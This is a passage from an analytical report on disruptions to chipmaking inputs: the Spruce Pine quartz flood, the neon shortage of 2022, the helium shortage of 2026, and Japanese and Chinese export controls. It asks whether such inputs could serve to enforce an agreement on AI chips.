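The plants were damaged less than the town. The Quartz Corp (2024) said on 2 October that the damage was mostly to secondary units and that it had large stocks of partly processed quartz in Norway and safety stocks of finished product. Two days later, Sibelco reported in *Progress with Spruce Pine Recovery Activities* only minor damage and no harm to its finished stock. The main obstacle was electricity, which depended on power lines outside the plants.

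Sibelco restarted production and shipments on 10 October, after 14 days, and then worked back towards full capacity. The Quartz Corp still hadn't restarted nearly three weeks after the storm, according to The New York Sun's *Weeks After Helene Devastates North Carolina*. The company later began a gradual restart, while up to a quarter of its workers helped the local community instead. It expected to need some more weeks to return to normal.

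Business took longer to recover than production. Sibelco (2025) said its quartz business was still recovering from the hurricane in the first half of 2025, and repeated this in its full-year results. But both times it also blamed the tariff dispute between the United States and China, so these results don't show how much of the lost revenue was due to the flood.

### Predictions and prices

News reports in the week of the flood were alarming. Michigan Public's *A tiny town just got slammed by Helene* (2024) said the flood "could massively disrupt the tech industry". Hunterbrook, whose affiliated fund trades on its reporting, quoted a claim from Ed Conway's book *Material World* that losing the two mines could end world production of chips and solar panels within six months. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Hurricane Helene shuts down critical mines, endangering AI chip supply*, reported that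 Conway also wrote that replacing Spruce Pine's quartz would take "months. Poss yrs".

The chipmakers TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Infineon all expected no significant disruption because they had enough stock, according to Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production* (2024). They were right, and wafer makers worldwide shipped more silicon in the last quarter of 2024 than a year earlier.

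Prices fell because solar production was falling. On 11 October, with The Quartz Corp still closed, SMM's *Severe weather overseas affects supply side* (2024) described a surplus of quartz in China and predicted further price cuts. Some long-term contracts had been at about 175,000 yuan a tonne at the start of the year, but crucible makers now wanted to pay 110,000 to 120,000. By December, new contracts for imported quartz were at 90,000 to 100,000 yuan, more than 30 per cent below that year's long-term contract prices, according to SMM's *New Orders Renegotiated* (2024). Prices rose slightly at some point that winter, when wafer makers increased production and some foreign ore was hard to get, but the rise did not last. A year later the listed price was 79,000 yuan.

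The flood therefore came at a lucky time for buyers. Quartz had been scarce during the solar boom, but PV Tech reported that the Chinese price of high-purity sand had fallen from 415,000 yuan a tonne to 75,000 before the hurricane. A two-week closure at the height of the boom could have been much more disruptive, at least for solar companies.

The flood does not refute Conway's prediction either, because the prediction was about a long closure and the mines closed only briefly. The mistake that week was to infer a long closure from pictures of a flooded town.

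The table compares the four closures. "Unknown" again means no named source gives a figure. The entries for BT resin and most of those for Naka come from general industry knowledge.

| | Shirakawa wafers | BT resin | Naka fab | Spruce Pine quartz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world supply | About 22% in 2010 | Most; exact share unknown | Renesas made about 40% of car microcontrollers; Naka's share unknown | 70 to 90% of chip crucibles (an author's estimate) |
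| Time fully stopped | 40 days | Some weeks | Nearly 12 weeks | 14 days at Sibelco; longer at The Quartz Corp |
| Return to normal output | Late June or July (target) | About two months | About the end of September | Unknown |
| Stocks | Wafers made before the earthquake; amount unknown | Unknown | Some finished chips; amount unknown | Quartz in Norway and at customers; amount unknown |
| Price | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Fell by over 30% on new contracts, because of solar |
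| Effect on chip output | Small | No lasting shortage | Severe for car microcontrollers | None reported |
| Changes afterwards | Shirakawa stayed a main Shin-Etsu site | Second plant in Thailand | Renesas prepared other fabs to make the same chips | China promoted its own quartz; Sibelco kept expanding at Spruce Pine |

### Whether anything can replace Spruce Pine

The American Ceramic Society claims that if Spruce Pine stopped shipping, the world's advanced chip production "would halt within months". This assumes that stocks along the whole supply chain are small and that no other quartz is good enough, and both assumptions are doubtful.

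The best figure for stocks comes from June 2025, after the tariff dispute had interrupted American exports to China. SMM's *Normal production and delivery of imported high-purity quartz sand for PV crucibles* (2025) estimated that Chinese stocks of imported quartz would last about four more months. The sand was for solar crucibles, and some may not have been pure enough for chips. But crucibles, ingots and wafers already made would add to the supply.

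**Synthetic quartz** is the most direct substitute. Goodin says that manufactured quartz crystal can replace the natural kind but rarely does, because it costs too much. In 2025 it cost about $200 a kilogram, while the dearest natural high-purity quartz cost about $12. Suppose a crucible contains 60 kilograms of quartz and yields enough silicon for 1,000 wafers. The quartz would then cost

- 60 × $12 ÷ 1,000 = $0.72 per wafer if natural, and
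- 60 × $200 ÷ 1,000 = $12 per wafer if synthetic.

A solar company could not afford to replace the natural quartz in its crucibles with synthetic silica, but a chipmaker that sells a finished wafer of advanced logic for well over $10,000 would barely notice the added cost. The technology is already in use in some crucibles for chip-grade silicon, which have a lining of synthetic silica inside a shell of natural quartz. The difficulty would be building enough production capacity and qualifying the new crucibles, and there is no public estimate of how long that would take.

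**Blending** makes the supply last longer. Only the inner layer of a crucible touches the silicon, so makers can use cheaper sand for the middle and outer layers. Chinese solar crucibles already combine domestic and imported sand, according to SMM. A country that lost most of its American quartz could reserve the rest for inner layers, and then for crucibles used in chip making.

Few **other deposits** have produced quartz of this grade in quantity. Goodin lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, India and Russia as producers of high-purity quartz. TechInsights' *Hurricane Helene Disrupts Access to the World's most Critical Quartz Mine* judged the alternatives in Africa, Brazil and Russia inferior. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese quartz approved for semiconductor equipment and DRAM manufacturing* reported that a Russian company can supply modest amounts for chip crucibles, and found no other source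 outside Spruce Pine with significant volumes in September 2026.

China has the strongest reason to find a substitute, since it accounts for about 70 per cent of the world's imports of high-purity quartz, according to China Daily (2025). In April 2025, as the trade war escalated, its government classified this quartz as a separate mineral and announced deposits in Henan and Xinjiang. The discoveries were several years old, so the announcement was probably timed as a message to Washington, as Bloomberg Law's *China Announces Quartz Discovery Vital to Chips to Rival US Mine* (2025) suggests. Goodin puts the announced reserves at over 35 million tons. That would last for centuries if all of it could be purified to the right grade, but there are no public figures for how much is usable or what it would cost to develop.

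Pilot production from these deposits reached a purity of 99.995 to 99.998 per cent, according to Project Blue's *China strategically lists HPQ ore as 174th mineral resource type* (2025). That leaves 20 to 50 parts per million of impurities, compared with fewer than 10 in Spruce Pine's best quartz, which is more than 99.999 per cent pure. In 2026 geologists added a possible source in Tibet. Bela's *Tibet quartz discovery boosts China's self-sufficiency push for hi-tech materials* (2026) reported their judgement that its rock could yield quartz above 99.995 per cent, but they had studied rock samples, not a mine.

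Chinese quartz seems to be good enough for many solar crucibles. An analyst told Lu (2025), in *China Adds High-Purity Quartz to Nation's List of Mineral Species, Boosting Self-Sufficiency*, that some crucible makers have tried it and found that the crucibles lasted as long as expected. SMM publishes impurity limits for imported inner-layer sand and for what appears to be the Chinese kind. The limits for the latter are stricter for aluminium, sodium, potassium and calcium, and looser only for lithium. Yet in December 2024 buyers paid about 60,000 yuan a tonne for Chinese sand and at least 90,000 for imported sand. The imported sand presumably has advantages that the limits don't cover, such as fewer bubbles in the glass or less variation between batches.

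Spruce Pine quartz is harder to replace in chip making. By September 2026 the Chinese company Jiangsu Pacific Quartz was supplying the toolmakers Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, and a Chinese memory maker had approved its material. But these products are tubes, plates and wafer holders for machines that process finished wafers, so the quartz never touches molten silicon. The same month, a joint venture of the Chinese firm Grandit said it would invest 1.1 billion yuan ($164 million) in semiconductor-grade quartz, according to Yicai Global's *China's Grandit Jumps on USD164 Million Plan* (2026).

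As of 2026, other quartz can replace Spruce Pine's in most solar crucibles. For chip crucibles, Spruce Pine's quartz is largely irreplaceable over a period of months, but probably replaceable over several years. The American Ceramic Society says that China has failed to make advanced chip-grade silicon at scale because it has no Spruce Pine of its own. But Chinese companies have been buying Spruce Pine's quartz all along, so the deposit's location can't explain their difficulties.

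Meanwhile, the weak solar market has been reducing capacity at Spruce Pine. Kay reported in *The Quartz Corporation closes plant at Altapass* that the company had closed one of its plants there indefinitely and cut 20 to 30 jobs. Spare plants like this one would help the world recover from another flood, but not the target of an American embargo.

### How an embargo would differ

After both disasters, everyone with influence over the supply tried to restore it. Renesas's customers sent people to repair its fab, Shin-Etsu turned to its other wafer plants, and electricity crews in North Carolina rebuilt the lines to the quartz plants. In an embargo, the supplier's government would work against such efforts. The target could not expect help from the supplier's other plants, and the outage would last as long as the political dispute. An embargo could therefore do far more damage than a flood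 that closed the same mines.

But some of the stocks that protected buyers in 2024 were outside American territory. The Quartz Corp expected to keep supplying its customers from Norway, and could do so during an American embargo unless the Norwegian government or the company's owners joined in. BRG similarly says that quartz passes through private companies, foreign owners and crucible makers, with no single point where a government can cut off the supply. The United States would also have to stop the target from buying crucibles or finished wafers made in other countries with American quartz. An embargo on one country has to close each of these routes separately, whereas a flood that closes the mine cuts them all off at once.

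Accidents are also a poor guide to how hard buyers would try to find a substitute. After Helene, Project Blue expected the scare to encourage investment in synthetic quartz and other sources. But the mines soon reopened and prices were falling, so an investor in expensive synthetic quartz would have had to compete with cheap natural quartz within months. An embargo that looked permanent would guarantee such an investor a market. This may be why the tariff dispute, which threatened to last, made Chinese sand more attractive to crucible makers in the spring of 2025, until the dispute eased.

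Quartz is also easy to stockpile, because the sand keeps indefinitely. At December 2025 prices, the 40,000 tonnes of American quartz that China's crucible makers bought each year would cost about 3.2 billion yuan, or $450 million. A reserve for chip crucibles alone would cost much less, even if it needed more expensive grades, so China could afford to store several years' supply before breaking an agreement.

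## Case reports: the neon shortage of 2022 and the helium shortage of 2026

The quartz mines at Spruce Pine reopened within weeks, but two wars have interrupted supplies of chipmaking gases for much longer. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 stopped about half the world's production of chip-grade neon. The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, cut off about 30 per cent of the world's helium, and supply had not recovered by November. These long interruptions are more like an embargo than the accidents of 2011 and 2024 were. Yet no public report describes a fab cutting its output for lack of either gas.

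### Why lithography lasers need neon

Deep ultraviolet lithography machines get their light from excimer lasers. In the most advanced type, the laser chamber holds neon with a few per cent of argon and a trace of fluorine. Argon doesn't normally bond with other elements, but an electric pulse briefly binds its atoms to fluorine atoms, and each pair gives off ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres as it falls apart. Lasers for coarser layers use krypton instead of argon. The neon atoms carry energy from the pulse to the other gases by colliding with them, but do not react.

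A laser therefore doesn't use neon up. But the fluorine slowly reacts with the metal parts of the chamber, and impurities build up, so the machine regularly vents some of the gas and adds fresh gas. Almost all the neon a fab buys replaces vented gas. The fab can save neon by venting less often, or by capturing the vented gas and cleaning it.

EUV machines don't need neon to produce their light, because they use a carbon dioxide laser to heat droplets of molten tin until they glow. Exiger's *Semiconductor-Grade Neon Gas Supply Shortage Alert* (2022) predicted that the shortage would most hurt makers of older chips, those at about 10 nanometres and above. But a complete cut-off would have stopped AI chip production too, since the chips' coarser layers still need deep ultraviolet light.

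### Steelworks in Russia, purifiers in Ukraine

Neon makes up only about 18 parts per million of air, so extracting it pays only where a plant already separates huge amounts of air for another purpose. Steelworks do this to get the oxygen they blow into molten iron. The Soviet Union equipped many of its steelworks to capture neon, and the industry stayed there after the country broke up. By 2022, Russian steelworks supplied most of the crude gas that Ukrainian firms purified, according to Opportimes' *Ukraine supplies 50% of refined neon worldwide* (2022).

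The two largest purifiers were Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa. Neither could continue production as of 11 March, according to a 2022 briefing from the US International Trade Commission (USITC). Russian forces destroyed or seized the Ingas plant during the siege of Mariupol, according to the risk-tracking site PolicyRisk. The supply chain had a chokepoint on each side of the border, since the Russian steelworks could have cut off supply as easily as the Ukrainian purifiers.

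Estimates of how much neon came from Ukraine range from under half to most of the world's supply, mainly because they measure different things.

- Alper (2022), in *Ukraine halts half of world's neon output for chips, clouding outlook*, counted only chip-grade gas and only Ingas and Cryoin, and calculated 45 to 54 per cent from company and market-research figures.
- Evertiq's *Ukrainian-Russian conflict affects semiconductor gas supply* gives nearly 70 per cent, an estimate by the research firm TrendForce. It covers all of Ukraine and all neon, and describes capacity, which is usually higher than output.
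- A forum post, *Ukraine Conflict*, puts Russia and Ukraine together at about 90 per cent. It attributes 65 per cent to one company, Iceblick, with plants in both Moscow and Odesa.

The forum post gives no source for its figures. Alper's calculation is the most useful of the three because it is for the grade of neon that fabs buy. Chipmakers used about 540 tonnes of neon a year at the time, so the two firms' share was roughly 240 to 290 tonnes.

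The world's steelworks could produce far more neon than this. About 43 million tonnes of air contain 540 tonnes of neon and about 10 million tonnes of oxygen, and steelworks worldwide use something like ten times that much oxygen each year. Any country with a large steel industry could therefore supply itself with neon once it had the equipment to capture and purify it. Ukraine's position depended on equipment that others could have bought but hadn't, which made it a much weaker chokepoint than the skills needed to make an EUV mirror.

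### How fabs got through 2022

Neon prices rose by more than 600 per cent after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, according to USITC. They soon fell back to about their old level. In 2022 they at least tripled, according to the financial news site The Deep Dive, which cautions that most buyers have long-term contracts and don't pay the market price. The 2014 price rise probably helped the industry cope in 2022, because laser makers had since adjusted their machines to use less neon and chipmakers had a reason to hold larger stocks.

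In March 2022 chipmakers said they had enough neon for the time being, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine Halts Output of Neon Gas, Chip Production at Risk*. Exiger expected many to have enough for a disruption of two or three months. If that meant two or three months of normal use, stocks would have been just about sufficient, because losing half the supply creates a shortfall of 2.25 months of use on the earlier assumption that other sources replace a further 5 percentage points of demand each month. If it meant only enough to cover the missing half for that long, stocks equalled four to six weeks of normal use, and other sources would have had to replace the lost supply about twice as fast.

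Other sources of neon grew quickly. Samsung and SK Hynix already had neon plants in China or contracts with Chinese producers, according to The Deep Dive. PolicyRisk reports that China expanded its purification capacity by 85 per cent in 2022 and 2023. In South Korea, the steelmaker POSCO and the gas firm TEMC had started producing neon at a steelworks just before the invasion. By autumn 2022, SK Hynix was getting about 40 per cent of its neon from Korean producers. Fabs also began to invest in recycling.

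The lack of reported losses is fairly good evidence that the neon shortage caused no serious losses in the spring and summer of 2022, when fabs were running close to full capacity and listed companies would have had to tell investors about a serious stoppage. The evidence is weaker for later months, because demand for chips fell in the second half of the year and memory makers cut production in response. The cuts reduced their need for neon and would have hidden any small loss that a shortage caused.

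Chipmakers had less scope to get neon by outbidding other buyers than they would later have with helium, because they already used so much of the world's supply. Exiger cites an estimate of about half, and the forum post gives 70 per cent. Replacing Ukrainian neon therefore depended largely on new production and lower use, and both proved possible within months. Anyone using neon to enforce an agreement would have to expect the same response, and much of the new capacity is in China.

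### What helium does in a fab

Chipmakers use more helium than any other industry, having overtaken medical imaging, according to Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* (2026). They use it mainly for cooling. During etching, a hot plasma strikes the wafer inside a vacuum chamber. The wafer touches its cooled support at only a few microscopic points, so it would overheat if the machine didn't fill the gap with a little helium, which is chemically inert and conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen.

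Helium also serves as a carrier gas, which moves the vapour of another chemical into a chamber without reacting with it. Technicians use helium to find leaks by spraying it around the seals of a vacuum chamber and measuring whether any gets in. It suits this task because its atoms pass through very small gaps. EUV machines also need helium for cooling, according to Zafar (2026), in *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*.

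A fab can recapture much of the helium it uses for cooling, but the helium that technicians spray around a seal to test for leaks escapes. No other gas does all these jobs at a reasonable price. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), a physicist said that neon could replace helium for cooling but would cost far more.

### The shortage of 2026

Helium collects underground over millions of years as radioactive elements decay, and producers separate it from natural gas. Qatar produces it at Ras Laffan, the world's largest liquefied natural gas (LNG) plant. Qatar made about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025, or a third, according to US Geological Survey figures in Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*. The share Jackson gave ChinaTalk for Ras Laffan was about half that, and may cover only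 part of the complex.

Fortune (2026) reported that QatarEnergy stopped production on 2 March after Iranian drone attacks and declared force majeure two days later. The company expected the damage from further strikes that month to take years to repair and to cut its annual helium exports by 14 per cent, which is only about 5 per cent of world output. Most of the shortage came from the halt in production and from Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of Qatar.

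Helium is hard to ship and store. It travels as a liquid a few degrees above absolute zero, and even the best containers keep it for only about 45 days before it warms up and escapes. *War in Iran Threatens Helium Supplies for the World's MRI Machines* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the closure stranded about 200 of the world's 6,000 or so containers. It also reports that Algeria, another large producer, responded to a 60 per cent rise in European gas prices by sending more of its gas to Europe through pipelines without liquefying it first, which leaves the helium in the gas instead of extracting it.

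Governments then began to protect their own supplies. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April. China moved to build a reserve in June (DIGITIMES, *China moves to build helium reserve*, 2026) and temporarily banned exports on 10 July. Hsiao interpreted the ban as a sign that Beijing expected the disruption to last (*China's temporary helium export ban*, 2026). The ban probably took little helium off the world market, because China imports more than 83 per cent of its helium (Liu, *Medical scans and chips*, CNN).

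Neither country seems to have aimed these measures at a rival. But they illustrate a risk for any state that withholds a widely used material. Other governments may respond to the shortage by hoarding, which would worsen it for countries outside the dispute.

Asian chipmakers turned to the United States, the world's largest helium producer, and Wang found that it had become their main source by mid-July. A second article, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026), warns that they may now depend too much on the United States instead.

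On 23 October the US Department of Energy listed helium as a critical material. The listing makes more federal finance available to producers and means the government will monitor supply more closely, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026). The listing doesn't restrict exports. A 2018 list of critical minerals had included helium, but later versions dropped it because American supply looked secure. The government had also sold off its helium stockpile by 2024.

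Qatar's recovery was slow. Bloomberg's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026) reported in September that the suspension would last into November and early December for some buyers. By 10 November tankers were loading about half as much LNG as before the war, according to Bloomberg's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026). Helium comes from the same gas, so its output has presumably risen too, but there are no published figures. Cabral's *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule* (2026) reported on 5 December that the damaged production lines should restart by mid-2029.

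### Forecasts and outcomes

Early forecasts disagreed about how badly the shortage would affect chips. Tom's Hardware described the chip industry as counting the weeks until its helium stocks ran out. In April the rating agency Moody's warned that the disruption threatened the supply of chips for AI. *The AI economy runs on helium* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Moody's AI specialist David Pan as saying that AI processors "depend on Qatari helium" and that nothing could replace the gas at scale. The next day, *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (Oxford Economics, 2026) predicted no severe disruption, because chipmakers had reserves, recycling and alternative sources, and could easily outbid other industries.

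The two April forecasts were more alike than their headlines suggest. Moody's said the industry was managing the immediate crisis, and Oxford Economics said the strain would grow if the war continued. They disagreed mainly about how much the lack of a substitute mattered. A fab can have no trouble buying a gas that is irreplaceable in etching, as long as other buyers can be persuaded to go without it.

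In *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, TechInsights analyst Hutcheson (2026) made the boldest forecast, that the effect on chip sales would be a "nothing burger". Hutcheson looked at nine earlier disasters in the chip supply chain, one of which removed half the world's capacity for a packaging material. In the year after each, chip sales were on average slightly above their five-year trend. Hutcheson admits that the monthly differences could be noise. Total sales can also hide serious shortages of particular chips, such as the car microcontrollers that Renesas could not deliver in 2011. These disasters are also a better comparison for a war in the Gulf than for an embargo, because the owners of a damaged plant try to reopen it.

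By late June the optimists looked right. TSMC expected no significant impact, and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported none, according to Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov, an analyst at Moody's, told Petroni and Orru that chipmakers have "almost no sensitivity to high helium prices" and can outbid nearly all other users. Oxford Economics had given much the same explanation when it predicted the industry's resilience.

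Some supply problems continued into the autumn. In November, Marketplace reported that Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, had seen one of its three helium suppliers restrict deliveries. But a chemist who follows the market told Marketplace she had heard of no plant closures.

Spot prices for helium more than doubled early in the war and had tripled by October, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* (2026). But few buyers pay these prices. The consultant Phil Kornbluth told SAN, for *From party balloons to MRI scans*, that the open market normally accounts for about 2 per cent of demand and had perhaps grown to 4 per cent. Contract prices rose much less. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30 per cent from July.

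Even a tripled price would probably hardly matter to a maker of AI chips. Suppose an advanced wafer requires $10 worth of helium. Tripling the price would then add $20 per wafer. Spread over about 60 dies the size of an H100's, that comes to

$20 ÷ 60 ≈ 33 cents per die,

for a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Even if a wafer required ten times as much helium, the increase would be only a few dollars per die.

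It is harder to say how much of the industry's resilience came from outbidding other buyers and how much from stocks. Moody's put supply at about 184 million cubic metres in 2025 and demand at about 170 million, so the market had a surplus before the war. Gas companies also store helium underground, where it keeps far longer than in containers. Linde opened a salt cavern in Texas in 2025 that can hold over 85 million cubic metres. Quinn-Barabanov says that existing caverns hold more than the chip industry uses in a year. If so, they could have supplied every fab in the world throughout the war so far. An embargo that outlasted the caverns might do more damage than the events of 2026, but only if it also prevented chipmakers from outbidding other users for the remaining helium.

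### Taiwan's experience

Taiwan was the most exposed of the large buyers. Qatar supplied nearly 88 per cent of its rare gas imports in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). The figure includes other gases, but helium is the only one that Qatar exports in quantity. Taiwan also makes nearly all of the world's advanced logic chips, so if losing a helium supplier could stop AI chip production, it should have done so there.

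It seems to have done nothing of the kind. Ten weeks into the war, TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* listed TSMC's defences as supply contracts with several companies, large stocks and a recycling system that recovers 80 to 90 per cent of the helium it uses. Recycling changes the arithmetic considerably. If a fab recovers 85 per cent of its helium, it has to buy only the remaining 15 per cent. Suppose it then loses 88 per cent of its purchases. The shortfall is

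0.88 × 0.15 ≈ 13 per cent of the helium it uses,

which the fab might cover for a long time from stocks and new suppliers. Recycling also has a drawback in a shortage, because a fab that already recovers nearly everything has little waste left to cut.

Changing helium suppliers took Taiwan months, whereas qualifying a new source of tungsten hexafluoride takes 18 to 24 months. Helium is a single element that any supplier can purify to the same standard, so the main obstacle was getting containers to the right ports. Kornbluth told Axios in April that rerouted containers could eventually make up for more than half of the loss, and that supply would be tightest in the weeks before they arrived (*Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies*, 2026).

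The case is less conclusive than it looks because Taiwan's new main supplier was the United States, an ally that wanted Taiwanese chips and, as Quinn-Barabanov points out, had a strong interest in keeping fabs supplied. A government under an American embargo would have to buy its helium from Russia, Algeria or Qatar, at whatever premium they charged.

Recycling also makes helium a poor basis for material accounting. A fab that recovers 90 per cent of its helium buys half as much as an identical fab that recovers 80 per cent, so an inspector who counted deliveries could mistake better recycling for lower production.

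### Who went short

Suppliers began rationing helium within weeks and told some customers to expect half their normal amount. Kornbluth told Physics Today that chipmakers and medical imaging had priority over researchers and sellers of party balloons.

The reports from laboratories fit this ranking. A magnet that researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital use to scan rodents faced a shutdown because Linde could supply no liquid helium for the time being. The University of Connecticut's medical school needed about 2,000 litres to cool a second-hand machine and had to pay twice the usual price after its supplier declared force majeure. A researcher at the University of Osaka said that laboratories in Japan without equipment to recapture helium were increasingly shutting down their instruments.

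Suppliers gave medical scanners priority for helium, and the shutdowns that Physics Today described in April were at research facilities. Anderson had expected hospitals to be an afterthought, because they work with fixed prices and thin margins and cannot compete with chipmakers for gas. But gas companies did not allocate helium by price alone, and they chose to protect hospitals as well as fabs.

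A rough calculation suggests why laboratories lost so much. Chipmakers and medical imaging each use about a quarter of the world's helium. (*Electronic Gases Market to Reach $6.81B in 2026* (TechInsights, 2026) puts the chip industry's share at 21 per cent.) Losing 30 per cent of a supply of 184 million cubic metres leaves 129 million. If chipmakers and medical imaging take the 85 million they need, 44 million is left for users who normally take 85 million. Those users would get about 52 per cent of their usual amount, close to the halved deliveries many laboratories reported. The match may be partly luck, since the calculation ignores stocks and new sources.

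The same method gives an idea of how large an embargo would have to be. The table assumes that chipmakers outbid everyone, that medical imaging comes next, and that nobody draws on stocks or finds new supply.

| World supply lost | Chipmakers get | Medical imaging gets | Everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| 75% | 100% | 8% | None |
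| 90% | 43% | None | None |

Under these assumptions, hospitals would lose almost all their helium before any fab ran short. Even in the last row, makers of AI chips could produce as normal if they used less than 43 per cent of the chip industry's helium, which seems very likely, and if they could outbid makers of cheaper chips. No state controls close to 90 per cent of the supply. A general cut in helium is therefore a poor way to limit AI chips, and the same reasoning applies to any gas that AI chipmakers use much less of than other buyers do.

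The rationing suggests a narrower kind of denial. A few large distributors, including Linde, Air Liquide, Air Products and Messer, decide how much helium each customer receives. Their governments could order them to stop supplying one fab while they continue to supply hospitals and other chipmakers. That would avoid most of the harm in the table, but a fab that recycles well needs so little new helium that it could probably buy enough through intermediaries. A Chinese fab could also buy Russian helium from Chinese distributors, and an American or European order would not apply to them.

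## Deliberate cut-offs: what export controls on chip inputs have achieved

Since 2019, governments have restricted several chipmaking inputs. Japan slowed exports of three chemicals to South Korea, China has restricted a growing list of metals, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have kept advanced machines out of China. These cases are closer to enforcement than shortages caused by floods or wars, because a government chose the target and could set terms for ending the restriction. But none of the targets had broken an AI agreement, and many of the restrictions were licensing rules that let some shipments through.

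### Japan and South Korea, 2019 to 2023

In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans who had worked for it as forced labourers before 1945. Japan held that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. In July 2019 it tightened the rules for exporting three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use to clean and etch wafers; photoresist, mainly the grades for EUV; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible screens. Japan said that South Korea's own export controls were too lax and denied that it was retaliating for the ruling, but few people in South Korea believed the denial.

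Japanese exporters had been shipping these materials under general licences that lasted up to three years. Under the new rule, they needed a separate licence for each contract, and officials could take about 90 days to decide. Officials approved the first photoresist shipment after about five weeks and relaxed the rule for resist that December. Hydrogen fluoride took longer, and Japanese trade statistics show no shipments to Korea in August 2019.

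Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell from about $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020, but neither Samsung nor SK Hynix reported stopping a fab. A Taiwanese commentary, 愛傳媒's *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* (2026), claims that Samsung, SK Hynix and LG used up their stocks within three months. It gives no source, and the claim is hard to reconcile with fabs that kept running. But memory prices had collapsed by 2019, so chipmakers already had a reason to make less, and a small loss of output could have gone unnoticed.

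Korean firms replaced the acid quickly. Soulbrain expanded a plant that purifies it, using raw acid that Korea bought largely from China, and SK Materials began making the gas form in 2020. The fabs, which normally avoid changing materials, tested the new acid within months because they had no better choice. Photoresist was harder to replace. Japan's share of Korean imports of it fell only from about 93 per cent in 2018 to about 77 per cent in 2022. A Belgian plant partly owned by the Japanese firm JSR supplied much of the difference, so Korea reduced its dependence on production in Japan more than its dependence on Japanese companies.

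Japan's chemical makers bore much of the cost. Operating profit at Stella Chemifa, a leading producer of the acid, fell by nearly nine-tenths in the quarter after the rule began. Japan lost most of a small export business, while Korea lost no known chip production. Japan had seemed to have enormous leverage, because Korea exported about $127 billion worth of chips in 2018, roughly 1,900 times what it paid for Japanese hydrogen fluoride.

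The dispute ended in March 2023, when a new Korean president proposed to compensate the labourers from a Korean fund. Japan lifted the restrictions the same month, and Korea withdrew its complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Japan got roughly the settlement it wanted, but only after nearly four years and a change of government in Seoul, so the export rules probably contributed little. Korean fabs did not go back to buying as much Japanese acid as before.

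Japan approved most of the photoresist shipments, so it never really tested its stronger option, a complete ban on EUV resist, which could have stopped Samsung's newest production lines. The episode is therefore good evidence about restricting hydrogen fluoride but weak evidence about restricting resist.

### China's controls on metals

Japan largely withstood China's 2010 embargo on rare earths, but the USCC's account suggests that the embargo was more successful politically. Japan released the Chinese fishing captain whose arrest had started the dispute, though other diplomatic pressure may have mattered more. China then lost part of its hold on the market, as Japan spent about $1.2 billion on foreign mines, stockpiles, recycling and substitutes, and Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from over 90 per cent to about 60 per cent.

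Beijing concluded that it had too little control over its own exporters. More than 100 companies produced rare earths, and smugglers got around the embargo. The government cut the number of producers to six by 2016 and later merged those. A 2020 law brought its scattered export rules into one licensing system. The USCC expects such controls to work better in industries with a few state-owned firms than in those where many private companies compete.

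China has since used the system mostly in response to American measures. The table lists the controls that matter most for chips, with the USCC's view of what prompted them.

| In effect from | What China restricted | What prompted it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | American chip controls of October 2022 | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | American chip controls of the same month | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
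| February 2025 | Licences for certain indium, tungsten, molybdenum, bismuth and tellurium products | American tariffs | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them | American tariffs | In force |
| October 2025 (announced) | Licences for five more rare earths, processing technology and some foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | An American rule covering firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

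The suspensions began in November 2025, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. They were due to last a year, and China has now extended them by only two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the rare earth extension as part of continuing trade talks. The state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) presents the gallium and germanium extension as a sign of goodwill. The truce never covered the older licensing rules for seven rare earths, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out.

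No fab is known to have cut its output because of these controls. Carmakers suffered more, and in May 2025 Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked magnets. Some metal also reached the United States despite the ban on sales there. In early 2025 American companies imported unusually large amounts of antimony from Thailand and Mexico, which suggests that traders were sending Chinese metal through third countries. China had tried to prevent this by extending the ban to foreign companies that resold its metals, and it warned South Korean manufacturers of transformers and batteries that they could face sanctions.

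The controls worked better as bargaining tools. In late May 2025 the United States told its chip-design software companies to stop selling to China. It lifted the order in early July as part of a deal to regain access to rare earths, which are also chip inputs. In November it also suspended for a year the ownership rule that had prompted the October controls.

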